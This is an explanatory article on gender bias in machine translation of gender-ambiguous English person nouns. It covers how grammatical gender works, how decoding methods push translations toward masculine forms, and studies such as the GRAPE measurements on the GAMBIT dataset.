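# Gender bias in machine translation of gender-neutral English person nouns

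## Why translating "doctor" can require a gender that English leaves out

The English sentence "The doctor finished the shift" has two ordinary translations into Spanish:

- **El médico** terminó el turno. (masculine)
- **La médica** terminó el turno. (feminine)

Only the article and the noun change. The verb *terminó* stays the same, and so does *el turno* ("the shift"), whose article is masculine only because *turno* is a masculine noun. If the doctor is tired, the adjective changes too, as in *el médico cansado* and *la médica cansada*. The English doesn't indicate which forms to use because "doctor" is here an ambiguous person noun, a noun for a person whose gender is not clear from the word or its context.

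Machine translation systems usually show one translation for each input. For the sentence above, such a system has to choose a gender that the English writer didn't state. Systems translate most ambiguous nouns as masculine and use feminine forms mainly for jobs that people associate with women, such as "nurse". Researchers call this pattern gender bias in machine translation.

### Grammatical gender and agreement

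Linguists recognise grammatical gender by agreement, meaning that an article, an adjective or, in some languages, a verb changes form to match the noun's gender. *Gender*, by Kibort and Corbett, starts from Charles Hockett's 1958 definition of genders as classes of nouns "reflected in the behavior of associated words". A special ending on the noun is not enough. Corbett's *Number of Genders* does not count English pairs such as "poet" and "poetess" as a gender system, because no article or adjective changes to match them.

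The grammatical gender of a noun for a thing, such as *turno* ("shift"), mostly carries no information about the thing. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "moon", which is masculine in German, feminine in French and neuter in Greek. But a noun for a person usually takes that person's gender, so *médica* indicates that a doctor is a woman.

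Languages differ a great deal in how much of this they have. Somewhat over half of the 256 languages in Corbett's sample have no grammatical gender at all. English has a little, since "he" and "she" must match the person they refer to, but the pronouns are the only place where it shows, and Corbett calls that arrangement typologically unusual. For translation the useful division is into three groups:

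| How the language marks a person's gender | Examples | "She is a good friend" |
|---|---|---|
| On most nouns for people and the words that agree with them | Spanish, Italian, Greek, Arabic | *Ella es una buena amiga* (four marked words) |
| Mainly on pronouns | English, Danish | "She" (one marked word) |
| Only in a few word pairs, such as Finnish *sisko* "sister" and *veli* "brother" | Finnish, Turkish | Turkish *O iyi bir arkadaş* (none) |

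Spanish and similar languages mark gender on nouns. *Translate With Care* (2025) adds Persian and Indonesian to the genderless group, whose speakers use one pronoun for everybody. Problems arise whenever the target language marks gender more than the source language does. From Finnish into English, the pronoun *hän* has to become "he", "she" or "they", and from English into Spanish, a noun such as "doctor" has to become masculine or feminine.

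Human translators also have to choose a gender, and they choose differently. In Daphne du Maurier's novel *Rebecca*, a dinner guest asks, "Same cook I suppose, Maxim?", and the book never reveals who the cook is. Nissen, in *Aspects of translating gender*, reports that the cook is a woman in the French, Portuguese and German versions and a man in the Italian and Spanish ones. For an equally unspecified secretary in a play by Bernard Shaw, the French, Italian and German translations use masculine forms, while the Spanish and Portuguese ones use feminine forms. Nissen explains such choices by "social gender", people's association of a job title with being "generally male" or "generally female". This association changes with society. About a century before Nissen wrote, most secretaries were men, and people associated the word with men. The five translators of *Rebecca* each made a separate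 decision about the cook, whereas a translation system applies the same tendencies for everyone who uses it.

### Nouns that hide the person's gender

Some nouns in gender-marking languages do not require a choice of gender. Italian *assistente* has one form for men and women, and the masculine and feminine singular definite articles both become *l'* before its vowel, so *L'assistente ha finito il turno* ("The assistant has finished the shift") leaves the assistant's gender open, as the English does. The translator must still choose when another word has to agree with the noun, such as "tired", which is *stanco* for a man and *stanca* for a woman.

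Other nouns have a fixed grammatical gender, regardless of the person's gender. Spanish *la víctima*, "the victim", is feminine even when the victim is a man, and German *die Reinigungskraft*, "the cleaner", works the same way. Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025) labelled translations of sentences from *GENDEROUS*, a test set of 510 English sentences such as "The assistant finished the work". They therefore labelled translations with *die Reinigungskraft* as neutral despite the feminine article. They labelled *der fleißige Reinigungskraft* as an error because the system had used a masculine article with a feminine noun. Anyone who counts genders in translations has to distinguish the gender of the word from the gender of the person.

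A masculine form can also be generic, meaning that it refers to a mixed group or to a person of any gender. Nissen gives the example of a romance novel in which a caterer arrives with "his staff". The edition for Spain uses *empleadas*, female employees, while the Mexican edition uses *empleados*, which may mean only men or both men and women. If a translation system's *el médico* is read as generic, it does not specify that the doctor is a man. The Real Academia Española, the Spanish language academy, defends this use of the masculine. The defence has some force for "doctor", though generic masculines may still lead readers to picture a man. It is much weaker when the same system writes *la enfermera* for an unspecified nurse, because a system that followed the generic convention would make the nurse masculine too.

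### When a gender is wrong and when it is only a guess

When the source contains a gender cue, a word such as "she" that reveals the person's gender, a translation that contradicts the cue is a mistranslation, and one example is enough to show it. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) shows ChatGPT translating a housekeeper called "he" in the English as the feminine *la governante*, and a farmer called "she" as the masculine *il contadino*. Another noun, such as "husband", can also be the cue. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (Vanmassenhove, 2024) reports that Google Translate rendered "my husband is a kindergarten teacher" into Dutch with *kleuterjuf*, a word for a female teacher. In some languages, the person noun itself shows gender. *Are all Spanish doctors male?* (Kappl and Kowol, 2024) reports that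 Google Translate took a German sentence in which a female doctor (*die Ärztin*) examines a male hairdresser and made the doctor a man and the hairdresser a woman in Spanish.

Where the source has no cue, as in "The doctor finished the shift", both Spanish versions are correct. In *Assumed Identities*, Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025) argue that a single such translation is neither biased nor unbiased, and that bias can appear only across many of them. They give the example of Google Translate from English into Greek, which used masculine forms for "CEO", "doctor" and "plumber" and feminine ones for "nurse", "secretary" and "cleaner". Vanmassenhove gives two French examples, each correct on its own: "you are beautiful" became *tu es belle*, addressed to a woman, and "you are smart" became *tu es intelligent*, addressed to a man.

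The two situations are not always easy to tell apart. Whether a sentence is ambiguous depends on how much text the system receives. If the previous paragraph names the doctor as "Dr Maria López", a system that translates one sentence at a time cannot use that information. It can also be unclear which person a pronoun refers to. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, built WinoMT, the best-known test of gender cues, from English sentences with two people and one pronoun, such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". The natural reading is that the doctor is a woman. But Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025), in *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, note that such sentences can be interpreted in more than one way, so some translations counted as errors may be based on defensible readings.

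Researchers disagree about the third difficulty, singular "they". Manna and colleagues replaced "he" and "she" with "they" to remove the gender cue, and counted neither gender in the Italian as incorrect. Hackenbuchner and colleagues counted a masculine or feminine translation of "The assistant finished their work" as incorrect, but accepted both for "The assistant finished the work". This stricter rule makes sense if "their" marks the assistant as non-binary, but if the word only leaves the gender open, it is hard to see why the two sentences should be treated differently.

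### Masculine default and stereotyping

When a system translates many sentences that don't specify a person's gender, its choices can reflect two tendencies. The masculine default is a tendency to use masculine forms whatever the job. Stereotyping is a tendency to choose the gender socially associated with the job. Both favor a masculine translation of "mechanic", so that translation is no evidence for one over the other. For "nurse", stereotyping favors a feminine form, while the masculine default still favors a masculine one.

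Hackenbuchner and colleagues chose occupations to separate a general masculine default from the effect of stereotypes. They took thirty from United States labour statistics: ten dominated by women, ten dominated by men and ten fairly balanced. Four systems translated the sentences. In Greek, German and Spanish, both the male-dominated and the balanced occupations came out masculine about nine times in ten. Stereotypes can explain little of this result for the balanced occupations. The feminine appeared with any frequency only for female-dominated occupations, such as "housekeeper", "receptionist" and "secretary". So the systems had a strong masculine default, which stereotypes overrode for a limited set of nouns.

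A change that makes a system produce more feminine forms can also make it more stereotyped, if the additional women are all hairdressers and nurses. The 2021 survey by Savoldi and colleagues treats the under-representation of women and the stereotyping of women as separate harms. It also gives a subtler example of stereotyping, in which a system uses feminine forms for "teacher" and masculine forms for the more prestigious "lecturer".

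### The two kinds of translation model

A neural translation model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which engineers tune on large collections of text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) from the source sentence and the translation so far. The system adds one token and repeats the calculation until the translation is complete. Current models come in two main designs, both based on the Transformer, a network architecture from 2017. In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder converts the whole source sentence into numerical representations of its words in context, and the decoder generates the translation from them. Developers train these models on parallel text, which consists of sentences paired with their translations. A decoder-only model, the design behind GPT and most other large language models,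 has no separate encoder. The instruction, the English sentence and the translation form one continuous text, which the model extends token by token. Its training text is mostly monolingual, and translation is one of many tasks it can do.

Vanmassenhove, writing in January 2024, classed Google Translate and DeepL as encoder-decoder systems. Language models have advantages over such systems in handling gender. They can take whole documents as input, so a cue several pages earlier may show which gender is correct, and users can ask them for both masculine and feminine versions. Neither advantage helps when a user simply asks for a translation of an isolated sentence. In an early 2025 test by Hackenbuchner and colleagues, GPT-4o gave masculine forms 77 percent of the time on average across Greek, German and Spanish, compared with 70 percent for DeepL and 71 percent for Google Translate.

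### From "We can fix that!" to the present

The 2021 survey traces the earliest account of the problem to 2004, when Frank and colleagues manually analysed the trouble that English-German systems had with gender agreement. The complaint that drew wider attention came ten years later, when Schiebinger (2014), a historian of science at Stanford University, wrote in *Nature* that Google Translate had repeatedly referred to her as "he" when she used it to translate Spanish newspaper interviews with her. She attributed this to "he" being more common than "she" on the web. She had raised the problem with Google and several language-processing experts at a workshop in the summer of 2012, and after listening for about twenty minutes they said they could fix it.

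The systems of that period were statistical. They searched large bilingual collections for matching phrases and chose among the matches partly by how often each occurred, according to *Machine Translation*, a case study from Gendered Innovations, the project that ran the workshop. The case study adds that balancing "he" and "she" in the data would not fix the fault, because the system would then assign the wrong gender to women and men at random. The system needed a way to work out each person's gender from the text, but that would not help with "The doctor finished the shift", which does not indicate the doctor's gender.

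Large counts began in 2018, after neural models had displaced statistical ones. In *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Prates and colleagues (2018) used Google Translate to translate sentences with about a thousand job titles into English from twelve languages with gender-neutral pronouns. The translations mostly used "he", and used "she" less often than women's actual share of the jobs would predict. That December, Google (2018) announced that its service would show both a feminine and a masculine translation for some ambiguous queries, instead of only one. In 2019, Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial and two academic systems on sentences with a gender cue, and found that all six were prone to gender errors in each of eight target languages.

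The number of studies then grew. The 2025 review by Savoldi and colleagues covers 133 papers, 51 of which propose a remedy, and half of those published in 2024 deal with large language models. They revisited the boast from the workshop and concluded that no simple technical fix exists. On 20 February 2025, they gave DeepL and Google Translate two Finnish sentences about a doctor and a nurse, both with the neutral pronoun *hän*. The English output was "He is a doctor. She is a nurse."

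## How a system turns probabilities into one gender

Decoding turns a model's next-token probabilities into a finished sentence. This step causes some of the uniformity in translations of ambiguous person nouns. With the usual decoding methods, a model that gives the masculine form only a slightly higher probability can still produce a masculine translation every time.

### The article usually settles it

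When a model translates "The doctor finished the shift" into Spanish, *El* and *La* are the obvious candidates for the first token. If the system picks *El*, then *médico* and *doctor* become likely, while *médica* has almost no chance, because Spanish writers hardly ever put *el* before *médica*. If the English adds that the doctor was tired, *cansado* follows for the same reason. The choice of article therefore sets the gender of the whole sentence before the noun appears.

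When Manna and colleagues traced how models produce Italian job titles, they counted the article as part of the title because articles are "the first locus of gender realization" in Italian. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, also look at the article, comparing the probabilities of *la* and *el* in a Spanish sentence about a protester. In their view, an unbiased model would give both words equal probability when the English doesn't reveal the protester's gender.

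The article can't always settle the gender. Italian *l'assistente* can refer to a man or a woman, so the gender isn't chosen until a later adjective, and Russian has no articles. Staliūnaitė and colleagues sampled many Russian translations of one sentence about a courier who thanked someone. The noun was always masculine, but the verb was sometimes masculine and sometimes feminine. In Russian, a masculine job title with a feminine verb is a normal way to refer to a woman, so the verb can settle the gender when the noun doesn't.

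### The probability of a masculine translation

The probability of a complete translation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the source and the tokens before it. Write *x* for the English sentence, *y* for a translation and *p*(*y* | *x*) for that product. The probability that the model makes the doctor masculine is then a sum:

P(masculine | *x*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *x*), over every translation *y* in which the noun for the doctor is masculine.

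The probability of a masculine translation is the sum of the probabilities of *El médico terminó el turno*, *El doctor acabó su turno* and every other masculine wording, however unlikely. The probability of a feminine translation is the same kind of sum over feminine wordings. The remaining probability belongs to translations that don't show the doctor's gender or that leave the doctor out by mistake.

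A system with a single output shows only one of these sentences, often the one with the highest *p*(*y* | *x*) that it can find. P(masculine | *x*) depends on all of them, so the output can be feminine even when masculine translations are more probable in total, or the reverse.

Nobody can list every possible translation, so researchers estimate the sum by drawing translations at random from the model and counting. Staliūnaitė and colleagues drew 128 for each input. For "The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair", OPUS-MT, a family of open encoder-decoder models, used a feminine form for the mechanic in only 43 of the 128 Spanish translations, even though "she" refers to the mechanic. With "they" in place of "she", all 128 were masculine.

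That second result could occur even if the probability was above zero, because the draws left out any token with a probability below 0.2. Cutoffs of this kind are a common safeguard against nonsense, though 0.2 is a high threshold. If *La* had a probability of 0.15 at the start of the sentence, it would not have appeared in the 128 draws or in any larger number.

### Two invented examples

The numbers in both examples are made up. In the first, a model translates 100 English sentences about doctors. For each sentence, it assigns a probability of 60 percent to a single masculine translation and 40 percent to a single feminine one. A system that always picks the more likely one produces 100 masculine translations and no feminine ones. The output would be the same if the probabilities were 99 percent and 1 percent.

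So when an occupation comes out masculine in nearly every sentence, the count alone doesn't show how strongly the probabilities favor the masculine. A remedy could lower the masculine probability from 90 to 60 percent without changing a single translation, while a drop from 51 to 49 percent would change all of them. Real output is seldom this extreme, because the probabilities vary from sentence to sentence. The masculine may have a probability of 75 percent in one sentence and 45 percent in the next, which would then come out feminine.

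In the second example, the feminine is the likelier gender but has two wordings:

| Translation (invented probabilities) | Probability |
|---|---|
| *El médico terminó el turno* | 48% |
| *La médica terminó el turno* | 28% |
| *La doctora terminó el turno* | 24% |

The feminine translations total 52 percent, but the most probable single translation is masculine because the feminine total is split between two wordings. Synonyms can split the masculine total just as easily, as *doctor* and *médico* often do in Spanish. The feminine is at a particular disadvantage in languages without one established feminine form. French, for instance, has both *auteure* and *autrice* for a female author, but only one masculine form, *auteur*.

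### Greedy search, beam search and sampling

Greedy search takes the most probable token at every step and never revises an earlier choice. In the second example it begins with *La*, which has a probability of 52 percent, against 48 percent for *El*. It then picks *médica* over *doctora* and outputs a feminine sentence.

Beam search, long the standard method in dedicated translation systems, keeps several partial translations at each step and drops the least probable. With a beam of two, it keeps both *La* and *El* after the first step. After the second step, the candidates are *El médico* at 48 percent, *La médica* at 28 and *La doctora* at 24. *El médico* stays in the lead to the end, so beam search produces a masculine translation, whereas greedy search produced a feminine one from the same model and probabilities.

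Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. Over many runs, the second example would come out feminine about 52% of the time, and about 40 of the 100 doctors in the first example would be women. Pure sampling also makes many unlikely and poor word choices, so developers usually restrict it.

The most common restriction is a setting called temperature, *T*. The system raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. A 60/40 choice stays 60/40 at a temperature of 1 but becomes about 69/31 at 0.5 and 88/12 at 0.2. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy search. Another restriction, top-p sampling, keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a set threshold. If the threshold is 90 percent and *El* has a probability of 92 percent, *La* can never appear.

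Recent studies of language models outside translation support this. *SPAGBias* (2026), a study of the places that models associate with men and women, found that a DeepSeek chat model sometimes gave almost equal probabilities to answers about a man and answers about a woman, and that a low temperature widened the small gap between them. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used a temperature of 0.7 because greedy decoding would "collapse the output distribution" to one likely response.

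A higher temperature can make a model choose women less often. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026), where models wrote text about people in various jobs, the odds that a model made the person a woman fell by 29 percent for each standard deviation of added temperature. In all but the most male-dominated jobs, those models chose women more often than women's share of the workforce would predict. A higher temperature probably weakens whichever gender preference a model has, and here the preference was for women.

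Sampling therefore brings variety back, but a reader who sees only one translation won't notice it. If two people each translate the same sentence about a doctor with a 60/40 sampling system, they get different genders 48 percent of the time. Each sees only one gender and has no reason to suspect that the other person's translation differs. If someone translates a long report sentence by sentence, the doctor may even change gender halfway through. A service has to show both translations to let readers know that there was a choice.

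Sampling also complicates testing. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026), which introduces tests for Basque, notes that researchers can repeat an experiment exactly at temperature zero, but people typically use language models at fairly high temperatures. Counts published from tests at temperature zero may therefore make a model's choice of gender look more uniform than it is for users.

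### Early experiments on search

Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, compared beam search with direct sampling in German-to-English translation. The task involves pronouns rather than ambiguous person nouns, but the mechanism is the same. Beam search gives much better translations than sampling, so a plain comparison would not have separated differences in gender from differences in quality. To match quality, they trained the beam-search model for only a third of one pass through the data. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, matched the 16.2 of a fully trained model with sampling. Where the human translation had "she", the sampling system also produced it 35 percent of the time and the beam-search system 4 percent. For "her" the figures were 33 and 2 percent.

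These numbers are large, but the design probably inflates them. A model that has barely begun its training has had little chance to learn when a German pronoun means "she", and this must account for some of the gap. Another of their results is easier to trust because it comes from fully trained models. Beam search and low temperatures shifted translations towards whichever pronoun form was more common in the training data. In translation from English to German, they raised the share of feminine pronouns, because *sie* can mean "she", "they" or "you" and is therefore more common than *er*, "he". In translation into English, where masculine pronouns are more common, they lowered the share of feminine pronouns.

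*To Diverge or Not to Diverge* (2024) found a similar effect in sentence structure. Beam search kept the structure of the source sentence more often than sampling did, and the difference was largest for structures that sampling kept about 40 to 50 percent of the time. A structure with a probability of 45 percent can be the most likely option if several others share the rest, like the masculine in the second invented example.

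Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021), in *Machine Translationese*, asked whether translation systems lose variety in general. They trained three kinds of system on about 1.5 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament for each language pair: a statistical system, an older neural design called an LSTM, and a Transformer. Each system then translated the very sentences it had trained on, which is the easiest test possible. All nine of their measures showed less variety in the output than in the human translations. Their counts for the French word for "president" include gender:

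| Source of the French text | *président* | *présidente* | Feminine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 93,774 | 1,490 | 1.6% |
| Transformer | 92,946 | 617 | 0.7% |
| Statistical system | 99,367 | 496 | 0.5% |
| LSTM | 95,272 | 291 | 0.3% |

The Transformer, the best of the three, lost more than half of the feminine forms. Many of the English sentences presumably said "Madam President", so some of these losses are errors, not guesses about a person whose gender was unspecified. The comparison is also between the training data and the final output, so it doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the model and how much from the search.

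Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation*, come closer to separating the two. They tested how making a system faster affects gender in its translations. Each test sentence contains a gender cue, as in "That physician is a funny lady!", so it has a correct answer. They trained Transformers with various shortcuts and ran each with a beam of five and with greedy search, which gave 56 configurations per language. The table shows how often the systems chose the correct gender for people whose gender goes against the stereotype for their job, such as female mechanics and male nannies.

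| System | Spanish BLEU | Spanish, correct gender | German BLEU | German, correct gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, beam of five | 33.2 | 44.2% | 27.2 | 39.7% |
| Greedy search only | 32.7 | 44.9% | 26.7 | 39.2% |
| All shortcuts together | 31.1 | 34.9% | 24.7 | 23.3% |

Switching from beam search to greedy search cut the Spanish running time by more than a quarter and barely changed these gender scores. The clearest drop was in German, where correct forms for women in stereotypically female jobs fell from 57.5 to 51.5 percent. The large drops came with the other shortcuts, which change the model's probabilities themselves by simplifying the attention mechanism, removing decoder layers or using less precise numbers. The study is good evidence that gender accuracy can fall a lot when BLEU falls only a little, but only weak evidence that the search method affects gender accuracy.

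In *First the Worst*, Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021) used beam search to recover the correct gender. Their system first translates the sentence as usual. It then builds a small network of variants in which *el* may become *la* and *médico* may become *médica*. The same model scores the paths through this network, and the system picks the variant whose gender agrees with the English pronoun. They tested it on WinoMT, the set of sentences with two people and one pronoun.

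With a beam of four and no selection by gender, the systems got 60.1 percent of genders right in German, 47.8 in Spanish and 47.5 in Hebrew. The gender variants alone changed almost nothing, because the model still ranked the same gender first. Selecting by gender, with a beam of 20 and the correct person marked in advance, raised the scores to 84.2, 66.3 and 65.3 percent. When a second program had to work out whom the pronoun referred to, the scores were only two or three points lower. So the model's candidates often included the correct translation, ranked a little below the first.

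In one of their German examples, a news sentence mentions a politician called Calderon "who had led polls", and nothing in the sentence reveals Calderon's gender. The model assigned a log-probability of −12.3 to the version with masculine *der* and −14.6 to the one with feminine *die*, which makes the masculine about ten times as likely. Earlier sentences in the article showed that the feminine was right, and with that information the system could choose *die*. For a truly ambiguous person noun there is no such information, so the method can only supply the two candidates.

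### Tests with language models

The systems in these experiments are now old, and language models often use different decoding methods. One newer method is to sample many translations and keep the one that scores highest on a quality estimation model, which rates translations without a human reference. Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) tested this method in *Watching the Watchers* with TowerInstruct, a language model tuned for translation. They translated English sentences with no gender cue into six languages, including German, Spanish and Russian. They compared greedy search with a choice among 50 sampled translations, and measured how much more often the output matched the feminine wording than the masculine one. A score of zero means balance, and a negative score means a masculine skew.

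Greedy search scored −45.67. Choosing among 50 samples with one quality estimation model gave a score of −46.84, and using a larger model gave −43.47. Translation quality improved in both cases. Zaranis and colleagues reasonably conclude that developers should choose the scoring model with care, but both differences are small compared with a skew of about 45 points. Sampling might help so little because it restores some variety, but the system then keeps only the translation with the highest score. Zaranis and colleagues found that most quality estimation models score masculine versions slightly higher when the source is ambiguous, so a small preference can again decide the outcome every time.

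Decoding can also influence later models, because developers often train a small model on the translations of a large one. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared small models trained on one beam-search translation per sentence with small models trained on ten sampled translations. On a test of gender cues, sampling raised the score from 49.2 to 51.7 for Swahili, from 49.4 to 50.5 for Igbo and from 50.8 to 52.3 for Bambara. None of these languages has masculine and feminine grammatical gender, so a translation usually contains nothing for the test to detect, and scores near 50 percent are about what chance would produce. The results are therefore weak support for the paper's claim that sampling reduces gender bias. It would be worth testing the method on Spanish or Greek, which do have masculine and feminine forms.

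None of these tests uses a current language model to compare greedy search, beam search and sampling on ambiguous person nouns. *When is more search useful?* (October 2026) studies how much extra search improves translations. It acknowledges that the scoring models may be gender-biased but leaves the interaction between that bias and search to future work.

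## Measuring the preference by counting many translations

Most tests of translation quality compare a system's output with a human translation. If the human translated "The doctor finished the shift" with *el médico*, a system that writes *la médica* loses points for two words without having made a mistake. The same happens if the genders are reversed. Tests of gender accuracy don't help either, because they need a gender cue, which this sentence lacks.

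Counting many translations can still reveal a system's gender preference. Suppose a system translates 22 different texts about a doctor and makes the doctor masculine every time. If it picked a gender at random each time, all 22 would come out the same gender only about once in two million attempts.

To measure the size of the preference, researchers need a reference distribution, a share of masculine and feminine forms to compare the count with. Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, used several. They translated sentences about jobs from Hungarian, which has gender-neutral pronouns, into English with Google Translate. They compared the English pronouns with employment figures for both languages' countries and with a Hungarian survey of which jobs people see as masculine or feminine. They found bias against both genders, but much more often against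 women.

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a general measure called GRAPE and applied it to translations from English into French and Greek.

### 9,805 texts about 436 groups of jobs

To cover the whole labour market, they used ISCO-08, the International Labour Organization's classification of occupations. It has four levels, with 436 groups at the finest. For example, professionals include health professionals, who include nursing and midwifery professionals, and the finest level separates nurses from midwives. The classification lets researchers pool texts that use different titles for the same job, and official employment statistics use the same codes.

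The team first searched more than 250,000 texts from two large collections for real sentences, but found usable examples for only 43 of the 436 groups. So they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, write the texts. They gave it a job title and told it to mention no other occupation, leave the person's gender unspecified and use one of five formats: a short story, news report, statement, conversation or presentation. Experts with doctorates in gender studies, social policy or sociology then threw out texts that weren't fluent or that revealed a gender.

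The resulting dataset, GAMBIT, has 9,805 English texts, or 22 to 23 per group on average. The statements average about 20 words and the presentations nearly 120. Other researchers have since extended the dataset to test quality estimation.

### Finding the gender in each translation

Six systems translating 9,805 texts into two languages produce almost 118,000 translations, too many to read by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore did the labelling as well, in four steps:

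1. The model lists every job title in the translation and writes a short definition of each.
2. A program checks that the title really occurs in the text, and drops it if not.
3. The program compares the definition with the official ISCO descriptions and drops the title if it matches none of them closely. This removes mistakes such as treating "master" as a job in "She is a master in her craft".
4. The model labels each remaining title as masculine, feminine or not clear.

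To check the procedure, the team had Claude write 29,415 texts in each language with the gender fixed in advance. The procedure found both the right job and the right gender in 98.3 percent of the French texts and 99.5 percent of the Greek ones.

Real translations are probably harder to label than these texts, because translation systems sometimes mix genders. In *ConGA*, Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026) give an example where the Italian translation of "you're still dry, you're just being nice" describes the same person with feminine *asciutta* and then masculine *bravo*. They tag every gendered word by hand, which catches such a switch, while one label per job would hide it. Even so, the results are too lopsided for labelling errors of a few percent to explain.

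### The GRAPE formula

Let *p* be the share of one gender among the translations that show a gender, and *p*<sub>ref</sub> the share of that gender in the reference distribution. Then:

GRAPE = (*p* − *p*<sub>ref</sub>) / *p*<sub>ref</sub>

A score of 0 means the system uses the gender as often as the reference predicts. A score of 1 means twice as often, and −1 means never.

With a 50/50 reference, *p*<sub>ref</sub> is 0.5. A masculine score of 0.92 then means that *p* = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.96, so 96 of every 100 gendered translations are masculine. The other four are feminine, so the feminine score is (0.04 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −0.92. With this reference, one score is always the negative of the other.

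The team tested Google Translate, three open encoder-decoder models from Meta (M2M100 and two sizes of NLLB), the small European language model EuroLLM, and Claude 3.5 prompted to translate. The table gives the masculine score against a 50/50 reference and the share of masculine forms that follows from it.

| System | French score | Masculine share | Greek score | Masculine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
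| M2M100 | 0.94 | 97% | 0.95 | 97.5% |
| Google Translate | 0.92 | 96% | 0.97 | 98.5% |
| NLLB, 600 million parameters | 0.92 | 96% | 0.91 | 95.5% |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.87 | 93.5% | 0.92 | 96% |
| EuroLLM | 0.86 | 93% | 0.78 | 89% |
| NLLB, 1.3 billion parameters | 0.66 | 83% | 0.58 | 79% |

All six systems strongly default to the masculine. Claude, the most capable general model of the six, uses masculine forms about as often as the much smaller version of NLLB. Manna and colleagues found a somewhat lower masculine share in Italian, about 85 percent, for the language models Llama 2 and TowerBase.

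### One gender per occupation

Most occupations get a single gender in almost all their texts. The overall figure of 96 percent masculine doesn't show this, because a system could also reach it by using the feminine for about one text in 25 in every occupation. On average across the systems and languages, 374 of the 436 occupation groups had the same gender in more than 80 percent of their texts, and 293 had it in all of them. Only about 30 groups were between 30 and 70 percent masculine.

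Chance explains very little of this imbalance, although small samples can be lopsided by accident. If a coin toss decided the gender in each text and every group had 22 or 23 texts, only one or two of the 436 groups would have the same gender in more than 80 percent of their texts.

Decoding makes the output more uniform than the model's probabilities, as in the invented 60/40 example, but this probably doesn't fully explain the uniformity. The texts about one job differ in format, length and story. If the masculine were only slightly more probable, some of those differences should have reversed the choice, but they seldom did.

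The larger NLLB model was again the exception, with about 285 one-sided groups in each language and more than 90 balanced ones. Google Translate had 427 one-sided groups in Greek. Its published count for French is 321, with 6 balanced groups, which is hard to reconcile with its masculine share of 96 percent. At least a fifth of the forms in each of the remaining 109 groups would have to be feminine, and those forms alone would make up about 5 percent of the total, more than the 4 percent that is not masculine. The figure may be a misprint for 421, which would raise the average from 374 groups to 382 and leave the conclusion unchanged.

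### Which jobs become feminine

All six systems used mostly feminine forms for a few jobs. These jobs were largely the same in both languages and include midwives, nurses and supervisors of cleaning and housekeeping staff. The masculine jobs include miners, house builders and judges, but also visual artists and high school teachers, whom people don't particularly associate with men.

To test this pattern, the team used Shinar's 1975 ratings of 129 occupations on a scale from 1 (most masculine) to 7 (most feminine). They matched the occupations to 97 ISCO groups and called a job masculine if its rating was below 2.5, neutral if it was between 3 and 5, and feminine if it was above 5.5. The next table shows their scores converted to percentages of masculine forms, with French first and Greek second.

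| System | Masculine jobs | Neutral jobs | Feminine jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2M100 | 97.5 / 98.5 | 98.5 / 97.5 | 71 / 67 |
| Google Translate | 98 / 99.5 | 97.5 / 99.5 | 54.5 / 73 |
| NLLB, 600 million | 98 / 97 | 97 / 97 | 53.5 / 57 |
| Claude 3.5 | 97.5 / 98.5 | 93 / 97.5 | 38.5 / 48 |
| EuroLLM | 97.5 / 96 | 93.5 / 89 | 45.5 / 39 |
| NLLB, 1.3 billion | 89.5 / 87.5 | 83.5 / 86 | 40.5 / 57 |

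The systems use masculine forms for neutral jobs nearly as often as for masculine ones, although people may see some of these jobs differently now than in 1975. Stereotyping shows only in the last column, where several systems still use masculine forms more than half the time.

The 48 percent average is most likely a mix of some jobs that are nearly always translated as feminine and others that are nearly always masculine, because few occupations had mixed results.

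### Comparing the counts with employment

With a 50/50 reference, the ideal is equal shares of masculine and feminine translations for every job, including miner and midwife. The team's other reference was the share of men and women in each job in France and Greece, taken from the European Union's labour force survey for 2011 to 2023. Which standard is right is a separate dispute about what a default gender should be.

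Measured against employment figures, the overall masculine scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.90 in French and from 0.38 to 0.72 in Greek. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues conclude that most systems use masculine forms nearly twice as often as would be expected from the employment figures. That fits French better than Greek, where systems typically use them about 1.7 times as often as expected.

These overall scores need care because they seem to use men's share of everyone in work as their reference. Working backwards from them gives about 51 percent men for France and 57 percent for Greece. But GAMBIT has about the same number of texts for every group, however many people work in it, and ISCO has many separate groups for crafts and machine operators, most of them largely male. A system that matched employment in every group would therefore probably still use masculine forms more than 51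 percent of the time and score above zero. Comparisons within one occupation avoid this problem.

The most striking case is in French. More than 90 percent of the administrative and specialised secretaries in France in 2023 were women, yet most systems made them masculine in over 80 percent of texts. Taking exactly 10 percent men and 80 percent masculine forms, the masculine score is:

(0.80 − 0.10) / 0.10 = 7

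The share of translations that are masculine is thus at least eight times men's share of the job. The ISCO group also contains office supervisors, who may sound more masculine than secretaries, but they are only one of its four subgroups and can't account for a figure above 80 percent.

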